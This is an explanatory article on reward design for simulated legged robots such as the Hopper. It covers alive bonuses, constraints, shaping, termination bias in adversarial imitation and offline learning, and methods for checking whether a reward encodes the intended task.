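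(Their formula for the return divides the sum of rewards by the episode length. The calculation above assumes that this means the full 100 steps. If it meant the number of steps survived, the alive reward would add exactly 0.2 to every policy's score and could not discourage falling at all.)

A larger gap in the reward is that an unnatural gait can score as well as a natural one. Bhattasali and colleagues compared a controller that copies the structure of circuits in the mammalian spinal cord with ordinary neural networks trained on the same reward. When the controllers set target positions for the joints, an ordinary network trained with PPO finished with a slightly higher return than the spinal model, but it flung its limbs about erratically and used far more mechanical power at every speed. This network was trained only once, but one run is enough to show that this can happen. The spinal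 model's natural gait came from its structure, not the reward. On a real robot, a designer would want an energy term like Fu and colleagues'.

### Limits in place of penalties

A penalty lets the robot accept damage in exchange for speed at a fixed rate, which the designer has to guess. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, replaced most penalties with limits. One kind of limit applies to the average of a physical quantity, and the other to the probability of an unwanted event, such as a joint leaving its safe range. The policy maximises its reward while staying within these limits.

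Their algorithm enforces each limit with a logarithmic barrier. If C is the policy's average cost and D is the limit, it adds log(D − C)/t to the objective, where the constant t sets the barrier's sharpness. The slope of this term with respect to C has magnitude 1/(t × (D − C)), so the term acts like a penalty whose weight grows as the cost nears the limit. With a limit of 10, the weight is 50 times larger at a cost of 9.9 than at a cost of 5. Far from the limit, the term barely penalizes the effort the robot needs.

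Kim and colleagues trained controllers for several legged robots with different bodies and tested them in simulation and on hardware. They report that they had to tune only one reward coefficient. The designer still chooses the limits, but these are in physical units. A motor's data sheet can supply a maximum torque, but not how to weight torque against speed in a reward.

*Constraints as Terminations* (2024) enforces limits by reducing future rewards. When the robot breaks a limit, the algorithm assigns a probability that the episode ends there. This probability rises with the size of the violation, up to a chosen ceiling. The simulation can continue, but the algorithm reduces the value of all later rewards by that probability. The method needs only a small change to PPO.

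The earlier formula for a risk of falling shows how strong this effect is. With a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that never breaks a limit is worth 100 points. A policy with a 5% chance of termination on every step is worth 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.95), or about 17. One that breaks a limit on only one step in 20, with a 25% chance of termination each time, is worth about 45.

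The method depends on positive rewards, because a robot that expected negative future rewards would gain by breaking a limit. Its developers tested it on Solo, a small real quadruped that had to cross obstacles, and reported that the robot kept to its limits well. The designer still decides which violations are serious by setting the limits and the maximum termination probability for each.

### Rewards that cancel and weights that adapt

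*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) compared ordinary reward terms for a simulated running humanoid, the MIT Humanoid, with potential-based versions, which follow the shaping theorem. The potential-based terms sped up learning only marginally, but their weights were much easier to choose because performance changed far less when the researchers scaled the weights up or down.

Suppose a potential-based shaping reward gives leaning a potential of −k and standing upright a potential of 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that starts to lean loses 0.99k on that step and gains 0.01k on every later step that it keeps leaning. Over an endless episode, the discounted total is zero for any k. An ordinary penalty of k per step would add up to −100k, so a tenfold error in the weight could easily change which gait is best.

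This cancellation also means that a potential can't protect a robot's joints. If the gait with the highest original reward damages them, it remains the best gait after shaping. The designer has to express every real preference, such as a limit on torque, in the original reward, and then find a potential that helps the robot learn.

*Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong, 2025) introduces ROGER, a method that adjusts the reward weights during training. ROGER compares the robot's penalties with preset thresholds. As a penalty approaches its threshold, for example because an early policy wobbles dangerously, ROGER reduces the weight on the main reward relative to the weight on the penalty. When the robot is well within the safe range, ROGER raises the relative weight on the main reward again.

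On a 60 kg quadruped, ROGER kept violations near zero throughout several training runs and earned up to 50% more of the main reward than comparable methods. On MuJoCo locomotion tasks, including a one-legged hopper, it matched training on the default reward or did up to twice as well, with up to 60% less torque and tilting. A real quadruped learned to walk from scratch within an hour without falling.

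Because the weights change during training, a rising total reward may reflect new weights rather than a better gait, so researchers have to track the main reward and each penalty separately. ROGER balances them automatically, but a person still sets the thresholds and defines the main reward.

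## Learning well from a wrong or constant reward

An agent can score well on a benchmark after training on a reward that contains almost no information about the task. It then gets that information from another source, often the rule that ends an episode after a fall. This is a particular problem when evaluating methods that learn a reward from examples, because a high score may be weak evidence that the learned reward is correct.

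### A classifier's output as the reward

Adversarial imitation learning replaces the hand-written reward with one computed from a classifier's output. Researchers start with recordings of an expert, such as a Hopper that already hops well. The classifier is a neural network that takes a state and an action and estimates the probability D that the pair came from the expert rather than the learner. The learner's reward rises with D, so it gets more reward when the classifier can't tell its behavior from the expert's. The best-known method of this kind is GAIL (Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning).

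Three common formulas turn D into a reward. The table gives their values for a pair that looks unlike the expert's, one that could be either, and one that looks like the expert's.

| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

All three formulas rise with D, so each gives its highest reward to the actions that look most expert. But they differ in sign, which matters because these algorithms implicitly give zero reward after termination, as Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*. Because D lies between 0 and 1, −log(1 − D) is always positive, like an alive bonus, and log D is always negative, which favours ending the episode.

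The third formula, from Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL), can be positive or negative. Early in training, the classifier easily recognises the learner's clumsy actions, so D is low and the reward is negative. If D stays at 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.99, continuing forever is worth −220 points, while falling is worth zero. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents trained this way often end their episodes early instead of imitating the expert.

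### Three states and a detour

The positive formula works poorly when the task is to finish quickly. In an example from Kostrikov and colleagues, the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, which ends the episode. The learner moves from state 1 to state 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal. For each move, the best possible classifier sets D to the expert's frequency divided by the sum of the expert's and the learner's frequencies.

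| Move | Share of expert's moves | Share of learner's moves | D | −log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| 2 to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.10 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route earns 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78. The detour earns 0.69 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.97 × 1.10 = 2.44. Going back costs nothing, and it lets the learner collect the reward for the first move twice. For the direct route to score higher, the move to the goal would have to earn about 50 times as much as the first move, and it earns only 1.6 times as much. With these rewards, the direct route is better only if the discount factor is below about 0.73. (The paper uses base-10 logarithms, which gives smaller rewards but the same ranking.)

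### A constant reward on the Hopper

Kostrikov and colleagues then fixed the classifier's output at 0.5, so the positive formula gave the Hopper 0.69 points per step whatever it did. The agent used no demonstrations but still scored around 1,000 points on the task's own reward, about a third of the expert's score. That was better than behavioural cloning, which trains a network to copy the expert's action in each state.

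The constant acted as an alive bonus. The paper doesn't describe how this agent moved, but standing still for whole episodes would explain a score of 1,000. The comparison with behavioural cloning is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers kept only every twentieth step of the demonstrations to make imitation harder. They say cloning is competitive with GAIL when the demonstrations are complete.

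So if GAIL does well on the Hopper with the positive formula, the learned reward can't be the whole explanation. Training the classifier better doesn't remove the constant. Once the learner imitates the expert perfectly, even the best classifier outputs D = 0.5, and the reward is again 0.69 on every step.

### A reward for the state after the fall

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* remedies this by learning a reward for what follows termination instead of assuming that it is zero. It adds an extra state that the agent enters when an episode ends and never leaves, marks that state with an additional number in the observation, and extends the expert's recordings in the same way. If the expert Hopper never falls, only the learner's data contains this state, so the classifier gives it a low D. If the expert's episodes end because it has completed a task, the state is common in the expert's data and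 gets a high D.

The return from the last step onwards becomes

last reward + d × (reward in the extra state)/(1 − d)

where d is the discount factor. Suppose D is 0.1 both for an untrained Hopper's steps and for the state after a fall. Under the AIRL formula, the agent then loses 2.2 points per step whether it is up or down, and no longer gains by falling. Computing the sum directly made training less stable, so Kostrikov and colleagues let the learning algorithm estimate it from steps recorded in the extra state.

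They also tested the remedy on a simulated robot arm that had to reach or push a block in as few steps as possible. The positive formula without the remedy failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations. Their full method, DAC, learned quickly from the same kind of demonstrations.

### Neutral rewards

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, objected that DAC treats all endings alike. In one of their grid worlds, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. The expert's episodes all end at the red door, so the state after termination looks expert-like whichever door the learner opened. DAC succeeded in 26% of trials, about the same as choosing a door at random.

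They proposed a "neutral" reward, which can be positive or negative. Suppose a perfect classifier gives R points for an expert action and nothing for any other. An agent that alternates between expert and other actions just before the goal then earns more than one that finishes, for any discount factor above 0.618. If other actions lose R points instead, alternating never earns more than finishing. The neutral reward succeeded in 97% of trials with the four doors, and in 91% and 97% on two other tasks with wrong ways to end an episode. The reward log D succeeded in between 83% and 93% of trials on these three tasks.

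One control experiment reverses the constant-reward Hopper setup. In an empty room where only reaching the goal ends the episode, an agent given a constant reward of −0.69 reached the goal every time.

But the neutral formula, log D − log(1 − D), is the one that Kostrikov and colleagues had found to cause early termination. The argument for it assumes that the learner can already collect rewards for expert actions, which a beginner on the Hopper hardly ever performs. Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, tested eight formulas on standard control tasks. The table shows results for five of them with PPO and five expert demonstrations, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1.

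| Reward | Hopper | Walker2D | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| log D | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1.10 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1.11 |
| D | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| e to the power D | 0.56 | 0.24 | −0.01 | 1.11 |

All five formulas work on the HalfCheetah, whose episodes never end early. On the other three robots, both formulas that can give negative rewards fail. The learning algorithm matters too, since the neutral formula did very well on another two-legged walker when Wang replaced PPO with TD3.

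The last two rows are a rough test of an oversized alive bonus. The exponential of D lies between 1 and 2.72, so it gives at least 1 point more per step than D does. The Hopper's score falls by nearly half, the Walker2D's by more than three-quarters and the Ant's to zero, while the HalfCheetah's hardly changes. Wang suspects that early learning suffers because even actions that look nothing like the expert's get a reward of at least 1.

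Wang also concluded that the bias towards long episodes may be less widespread than people think. But that bias helps the learner on the Hopper, Walker2D and Ant, because the expert stays up too. Good scores on those tasks therefore can't show that the bias is absent. The three-state tasks in *DERAIL* can reveal it. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert when long episodes were best and did worse than random when short ones were. A third implementation had the opposite bias. Comparing these implementations on the Hopper might therefore mainly measure the sign of their rewards.

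### Hopping from zero or negated rewards

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset of recorded steps and can't try out its own actions. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) changed the rewards in standard datasets from the D4RL benchmark. They replaced every reward with zero in one version, a random number between 0 and 1 in another, and the true reward with its sign reversed in a third. They then scored the trained policies on the true reward.

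The table gives average scores over ten training runs with an algorithm called ATAC. An expert scores about 100 and a random policy about 0. The "medium" data come from a mediocre policy, and "medium-replay" mixes the behaviour of many policies.

| Dataset | Score of the recorded behaviour | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 1.2 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
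| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Hopper, expert | 108.5 | 111.1 | 110.9 | 110.7 | 110.9 |
| Walker2D, medium | 62.0 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On the medium Hopper data, all three wrong rewards produced better policies than the true one because the Hopper stayed up longer before falling. Episodes lasted 808 steps on average with the true reward and at least 997 of the possible 1,000 with the wrong rewards. The policies trained on the true reward hopped faster, at an estimated 2.4 metres per second, compared with about 2.0 for those trained on zero rewards. These estimates are based on a score of 100 corresponding to about 3,230 points in the original task.

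On the random dataset, however, a score of 30.5 is about 970 points, which the Hopper earned over 959 steps on average. Nearly all of those points came from the alive bonus, so this Hopper had learned to stay up but hardly moved forward.

### Pessimism and missing falls

Li and colleagues use two features of offline learning to explain why an agent trained on a negated reward can learn to stay upright, when an ordinary agent should learn to fall over at once. One is pessimism. An offline algorithm can't test actions that are missing from the dataset, so many algorithms assume the worst about them. The policy therefore avoids situations from which it might leave the recorded data, even many steps later. They call this the survival instinct, and they prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem of maximising the given reward subject to staying within the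 data.

ATAC's settings show how this can outweigh the reward. When all rewards are zero and the discount factor is 0.99, the algorithm lets its value estimates fall as low as −200. Staying within the data is worth 0, so leaving it can look 200 points worse. With larger negative rewards, the floor drops to twice the worst return possible from rewards in the data. If every step lost 3 points, staying would be worth −300 and the floor would be −600.

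The other feature is the data, in which each recording stops when the Hopper falls. The long recordings are therefore those in which it hopped well, and in the medium dataset a recording's score is almost proportional to its length. A policy that stays in situations that are followed by a long stretch of recording has to hop, whatever reward it was trained with.

Learning well from a wrong or constant reward requires data that contain no falls. Before training on wrong rewards, Li and colleagues removed the steps on which a robot fell. Had those steps remained, a policy could have fallen while staying within the data, and the negated reward would presumably have favoured falling. The termination rule identified the steps to remove, so the edited data already reflected part of the task, which was to avoid falling.

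They also trained on the true reward with the falls removed, which separates the effect of the editing from that of the reward. On the medium Hopper data, training this way scored 88.1 with episodes of 840 steps, so the wrong rewards still did slightly better. But on the random data, the editing alone raised the true-reward score from 5.6 to 18.8, which accounts for much of the wrong rewards' apparent advantage. The editing also explains why another algorithm, CQL, failed with zero rewards on the medium Walker2D data. CQL scored 81.4 with the true reward and 2.0 with zero rewards, but it scored only 2.1 with the true reward once the falls were removed.

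The true reward also influenced the choice of settings. For most algorithms, Li and colleagues chose among up to four settings separately for each dataset and each kind of reward, picking the one whose policies scored best on the true reward. A user who had only the wrong reward couldn't choose settings this way.

The effect weakens when the data contain more ways to survive. In the medium-replay data, many kinds of behaviour keep the Hopper up, and agents trained on the true reward did far better than those trained on any substitute. On the mixed HalfCheetah data, where every recording lasts 1,000 steps, agents trained on the wrong rewards did worse than the recorded behaviour.

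### Datasets on which the reward hardly matters

Shin, Dragan and Brown reported a similar result earlier that year in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023). Before testing a method that learns a reward from human preferences between recorded clips, they checked which D4RL datasets needed a reward at all by replacing every reward with zero or the dataset's average. The table gives unnormalised scores for the AWR algorithm, averaged over three runs.

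| Dataset | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 1,046 | 1,127 | 955 |
| Hopper, expert | 572 | 617 | 428 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 |
| Small maze | 104 | 57 | 55 |

On the Hopper and HalfCheetah data in the table, a constant reward did about as well as the true reward. The maze was different because its recordings show an agent travelling to many random places, and only the reward identifies the right one. Shin and colleagues kept five datasets, none of them using the Hopper, on which the best trivial substitute lost at least about 20% of the true reward's gain over the worst substitute.

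AWR copies recorded actions and gives more weight to those that led to higher returns than expected. With zero rewards, all the weights are equal and AWR becomes behavioural cloning, so it still works on good data. But AWR also made poor use of the true reward here. It scored 572 points on expert Hopper data, fewer than a motionless Hopper would earn. On the medium-replay data, where AWR gained nothing from the true reward, ATAC gained at least 24 points on the normalised scale. The reward may therefore seem irrelevant on a dataset only because the algorithm uses it poorly.

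### Fixing the length of an episode

When all episodes have the same length, an agent can't learn to stay up merely because rewards are positive. Christiano and colleagues used equal-length episodes in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), where a network learned a reward from people's choices between short video clips. They had noticed that termination rules reveal information about a task even when the agent can't observe its reward. In the simulated robot tasks, they replaced termination with a penalty for leaving the permitted range, and the network had to learn this penalty as part of the reward.

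Software now encourages the same practice. The *imitation* library, a collection of imitation and reward-learning algorithms, stops with an error by default if episodes differ in length. A companion library, *seals*, provides fixed-length versions of several MuJoCo tasks, along with *DERAIL*'s diagnostic tasks.

Fixing the episode length makes the test harder. Without termination, a learned reward for the Hopper has to distinguish hopping from rolling along the floor. Fixed-length episodes also allow tests that the usual termination rule would prevent. Shin and colleagues recorded random movements of a cart with a pole on it and let every episode run for 200 steps, even after the pole had fallen. They then used preferences to teach three behaviours from the same dataset: balancing the pole, spinning it clockwise and spinning it anticlockwise. The balancing policy kept the pole up and the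 cart in view for 111 steps on average, compared with 23 in the data. Ending the episode when the pole fell would have favoured balancing and ruled out both kinds of spinning.

Adding termination can have the reverse effect. In the original version of Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, every episode lasts 500 steps, whether it succeeds or fails. Li and colleagues changed the tasks so that success ended the episode. They state that the original data would generally lack the bias that let their agents learn from wrong rewards.

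A fixed length is not enough when the dataset contains only good behaviour. All the expert HalfCheetah recordings last 1,000 steps, and ATAC still scored above 92 with every wrong reward, because staying within the data meant running like the expert. For offline benchmarks, Li and colleagues therefore recommend training on wrong rewards as well as the true one. They measure a dataset's bias as

best possible return/(best possible return − lowest return with a wrong reward)

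On a scale where 100 is the best possible score, ATAC's results give about 12 for the medium Hopper data and 1.7 for the medium-expert HalfCheetah data. A high score on the Hopper dataset is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm used its reward.

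## Checking whether a reward encodes the intended task

If an agent can score well after training with a reward of zero at every step, its score is weak evidence about the reward, and a designer has to examine the reward more directly to know whether it encodes the task. The available checks are easiest to judge on a case where the answers can be worked out by hand. The table uses Gymnasium's Hopper with the default reward, which has an alive bonus of 1 and a control weight of 0.001, and three other rewards that each change only one of these values. The behaviours are invented, and the returns are undiscounted and rounded to the nearest 5 points.

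| Behaviour | Speed | Squared norm of actions | Steps | Default | No bonus | Bonus of 5 | Control weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady hop | 2 m/s | 1.5 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 7,000 | 1,500 |
| Standing | 0 m/s | 0.1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 900 |
| Fragile hop, ends in a fall | 2 m/s | 1.5 | 400 | 1,200 | 800 | 2,800 | 600 |
| Dive | 3 m/s | 0.5 | 50 | 200 | 150 | 400 | 175 |

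An engineer who has to repair a real robot after every fall would probably rank these behaviours in the order shown, from the steady hop down to the dive. All four rewards put the steady hop first, but only the last two reproduce the whole ranking. If the control weight rose above about 1.4, standing would come first, so the reward would be misspecified.

### Comparing the returns of sample behaviours

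*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight sanity checks for rewards and applies them to 19 papers on self-driving cars. For nine of the rewards, Knox and colleagues could estimate the return of a car that stays parked and of one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine gave the car that crashes a higher return than the parked car.

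The table applies all eight checks to the default Hopper reward. Knox and colleagues treat failing any of the first four as a fault in the reward and failing any of the last four as a warning.

| Check | Default Hopper reward |
|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | The alive bonus encourages a way of behaving, without the shaping theorem's guarantee |
| Preferences that differ from people's | The fragile hop scores higher than standing |
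| Wrong tolerance of risk | Hopping beats standing even if a fall after 400 steps is certain |
| Loopholes an agent can learn | None among these four behaviours |
| Missing attributes | Hard landings and slipping feet have no penalty |
| Redundant attributes | The bonus and the termination rule both discourage falling |
| Design by trial and error | The Farama Foundation advises raising the control weight from zero as needed |
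| Incomplete description of the problem | The user chooses the discount factor |

The second check takes a few minutes and requires no training. It also shows how to repair the reward, since standing outscores the fragile hop once the bonus exceeds 1.33. An entrant found the walking competition's loophole in much the same way, by printing the reward terms. However, designers can only calculate the return of bad behaviours they have thought of, and they may not think of a HalfCheetah sliding on its back.

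### How much risk a reward accepts

A reward can rank individual behaviours correctly and still encourage too much risk. To measure this, Knox and colleagues take three outcomes and find the probability p at which a safe middle outcome is worth exactly as much as a gamble between the other two:

return of middle = p × return of best + (1 − p) × return of worst

For driving, the middle outcome is staying parked. All nine rewards scored driving above staying parked even for a car that crashed more often than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Under the strictest reward, this held even at 4,666 times the crash rate that Knox and colleagues estimated for such a driver.

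For the Hopper with a bonus of 5, the equation is 5,000 = 7,000p + 2,800(1 − p), so p is 0.52. An agent should risk hopping if its chance of finishing the episode is above 52%. With a control weight of 1, a one-in-three chance is enough. The engineer would surely want a threshold closer to 99%, which requires a bonus of about 331 points per step.

A bonus that large would not work for training, because standing would earn over 99% as much as the steady hop. Knox and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that the true reward is part of the task and should express the real tolerance of risk, whatever the current policy can do. If the agent then stays still, the designer can start from a better policy, or train with a small penalty for accidents and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. Mania and colleagues also used separate rewards, removing the alive bonus for training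 and restoring it for scoring.

Few designers distinguish reward terms that define the task from shaping terms, which are there to help learning. Of the 19 driving papers, 13 clearly included shaping terms. Knox and colleagues studied eight of these in detail and found that none identified which terms were shaping.

### Rewards tuned to one algorithm

Most designers choose weights by training an agent, watching it and adjusting. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 experts, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward this way. The paper also examines whether such a reward still works when the algorithm changes.

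The test task took place in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without hunger, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty at random. Each reward assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues compared 5,196 such rewards by training agents on them and counting the steps without hunger. When they changed the discount factor, the learning rate or the algorithm, the new ranking of the rewards was largely uncorrelated with the old one.

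They then asked 30 experts to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. 68% overfitted the reward, meaning that it suited their own set-up but did worse than an alternative across a wider range of set-ups. More seriously, 53% wrote a reward whose best policy was not the intended one. Many had judged how good each situation was by itself, whereas an algorithm adds up the rewards over time. The same habit could produce an oversized alive bonus, because a Hopper that earns one point per step for being upright collects 1,000 points over a thousand steps.

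The size of the alive bonus may be overfitted to the learning algorithm, since a bonus of zero suited Mania and colleagues' random search, while a bonus of 1 suited TD3 in Reda and colleagues' Walker2D experiments.

### Scoring a reward against a person's ranking

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned the comparison of sample behaviours into a number, the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person ranks some recorded episodes, or says which of two is better. The designer calculates the return of each episode and counts the pairs on which the person and the reward agree (P) and disagree (Q). The coefficient is

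(P − Q)/√((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

where X is the number of pairs that only the reward ties and Y the number that only the person ties. It ranges from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect match.

The four Hopper behaviours make six pairs. The default reward orders five of them as the engineer does and reverses only standing and the fragile hop, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Discounting changes the returns, so the table gives each reward's coefficient with and without it.

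| Reward | No discounting | Discount factor 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| No bonus | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Bonus of 5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Control weight of 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

With discounting, a fall at step 400 barely changes the return from the start of the episode, so the fragile hop scores nearly as well as the steady one. Muslimani and colleagues therefore score a reward together with its discount factor. A designer who checks undiscounted returns and then trains with a discount factor of 0.99 has not checked the objective the agent is trained on.

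The two rewards with perfect undiscounted scores are probably the hardest of the four to learn from. A bonus of 5 left Reda and colleagues' Walker2D standing still. At a control weight of 1, random actions give the Hopper an average penalty of 1 point per step, equal to its entire alive bonus. The coefficient measures whether the reward ranks behaviours as a person would, but training on a reward that does this perfectly can still get stuck in a local optimum.

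The result also depends on which episodes the person ranks. If the sample contains only the steady hop and standing, all four rewards score 1.

Muslimani and colleagues gave the coefficient to 11 practitioners who had to choose between rewards for the hunger-and-thirst task. With it, their success rate at choosing rewards that produced good policies rose by 41%, and 82% preferred having it to seeing the reward alone. The result is encouraging, but the group was small and the task far simpler than locomotion. A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), studies the coefficient as an aid to designing rewards by hand and introduces Soft-TAC, a version that can serve as a training objective for learning a reward directly from people's preferences.

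### Measuring the distance between two rewards

When a trusted reward already exists, a designer can compare a new one with it directly. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that needs no training. It is meant to be zero when two rewards differ only by potential-based shaping or a positive scale factor. The calculation has four steps:

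1. Collect a set of transitions, each consisting of a state s, an action a and the next state s′.
2. Remove the shaping from each reward R by replacing it with C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [d × R(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − d × R(S, A, S′)]. Here d is the discount factor, and S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn independently from the data.
3. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over the transitions.
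4. Convert it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. On a simple task where a point moves along a line, computing an approximate version for 25 comparisons took 17 seconds, while training policies on the same rewards took over four hours.

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on hand-written rewards for the HalfCheetah and the Hopper, using transitions generated by random actions. They rewarded forward or backward movement, with and without a quadratic control penalty, and for the Hopper they added rewards for backflips in either direction. The distances mostly matched the researchers' intuitions. But the EPIC distance between running and backflipping rewards was about 0.71 regardless of direction, which indicates no correlation between them. A simpler measure, based on the correlation between episode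 returns, gave smaller distances when both rewards favored the same direction.

"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" still advises against relying on the simpler measure alone. If episodes start in different states, reward shaping can change its value arbitrarily. On the point task, the simpler measure put two equivalent rewards 0.56 apart, while EPIC's estimate was below 0.001.

### How the distance treats speed, effort and the alive bonus

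EPIC's second step has a surprising effect on the Hopper's forward reward, which is the distance moved in a step divided by 0.008 seconds. Suppose the state includes the position x, and the average position in the data is m. With a discount factor of 0.99, the forward reward becomes

0.01 × (x′ − m)/0.008 = 1.25 × (x′ − m)

Nearly all of the forward reward is potential-based shaping, with position as the potential, so EPIC's adjustment removes it. The remainder depends on the Hopper's position rather than its speed, which may be why EPIC did not detect that a run and a flip shared a direction. The adjustment removes only the average of the control cost.

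The distance between two rewards with different control weights therefore depends on how far the Hopper travels in the data. Suppose the Hopper flails randomly, its positions have a standard deviation of 10 cm, and its effort is unrelated to its position. The default reward and the one with a control weight of 1 are then about 0.62 apart. If the Hopper instead covers 16 metres at a steady speed, with the same variation in effort, the two rewards are only 0.04 apart.

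An alive bonus can have no effect on the EPIC distance between two reward functions. If a constant k is added to every reward, its contribution after EPIC's canonicalization step is k + dk − k − dk = 0, where d is the discount factor. In data where the robot never falls, the bonus is such a constant, so EPIC gives a distance of zero between two reward functions that differ only in whether the bonus is 0 or 500.

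This follows from Gleave and colleagues' stated assumption that rewards are discounted and episodes never end. Under that assumption, adding a constant to the reward is harmless. But Hopper episodes do end, and including falls in the data only partly solves the problem. In versions of Gymnasium's Hopper before version 5, the robot receives the bonus even on the step when it falls. In version 5 it doesn't, and EPIC can detect the missing bonus. EPIC still can't detect the loss of all later bonuses, because that loss comes from the termination rule rather than the reward formula. A researcher could account for the later losses by recording the zero-reward state after a fall, much as Kostrikov and colleagues did for imitation learning.

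The episode-return measure does change with the bonus. For the four behaviours in the first table, the distance between the default reward and the reward with a bonus of 5 is about 0.24 under this measure.

### Which transitions to compare

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance between two rewards limits how much return an agent loses by optimising one instead of the other, provided that the data cover the behaviour of both optimal policies. The limit is loose. If the Hopper typically earns 3 points per step, its discounted return is about 300, and the theorem guarantees a loss smaller than 300 only when the distance is below about 0.06.

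They also designed a reward to make their own measure, the EPIC distance, fail. In a maze, this reward matched the true one everywhere except near one rarely visited spot, where it was higher than the reward at the real goal. The EPIC distance between the two rewards was almost zero when computed on transitions from an expert, but rose to 0.40 with a mixture of expert and random behaviour. Policies trained on the false reward averaged −30.4 points, compared with −5.2 for those trained on the true one.

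Wide coverage causes a different problem when a neural network has learned the reward. EPIC combines states at random, so it asks for the reward of moves that are physically impossible. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The network never saw such a move in training, so its output is arbitrary. Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a model of the environment to draw plausible next states:

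R(s, a, s′) + average of [d × R(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − d × R(S′, A, S″)]

S′ is now a state that could follow s, and S″ one that could follow s′. For learned rewards in a navigation task and a robot-arm task, DARD predicted the performance of trained policies significantly better than EPIC did. However, DARD needs a model of the environment and lacks EPIC's robustness to changes in how that environment behaves. Added constants cancel in this formula too, so DARD is no better than EPIC at detecting an alive bonus.

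### Training a policy and watching it

The usual check is to train an agent on the reward and watch what it does. This can expose behaviour that nobody thought of, which scoring sample trajectories can't. But the agent's behaviour alone doesn't show whether the reward is wrong or training got stuck. Someone who saw a Hopper stand still after training with an alive bonus of 5 might blame the reward, even though steady hopping scores higher than standing still.

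Different rewards can also lead to the same behaviour in a test. On firm ground, where a good gait never falls, the steady hop is the best behaviour under a bonus of 1 or 5, so watching the agent there would not distinguish the two rewards. If the floor is slippery and hopping at 2 metres per second carries a 1% risk of a fall on every step, the best behaviour depends on the bonus. By the fall-risk inequality, with a discount factor of 0.99, hopping is still better than standing at a bonus of 1, but standing is better at 5.

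A learned reward also needs to be tested on a new agent. Researchers usually train an agent while the reward is still being learned, then evaluate that agent. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) instead froze the finished reward and trained a new agent on it from scratch. They used HalfCheetah, with simulated preferences based on the true reward, and repeated the retraining 50 times for each amount of original training.

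As the original agent trained longer, it ran better, but the new agents did worse. After long training, most of the comparisons were between clips of good running. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model therefore learned little about how to get from flailing to running, which a new agent has to learn. HalfCheetah has no termination rule that could make up for the missing information.

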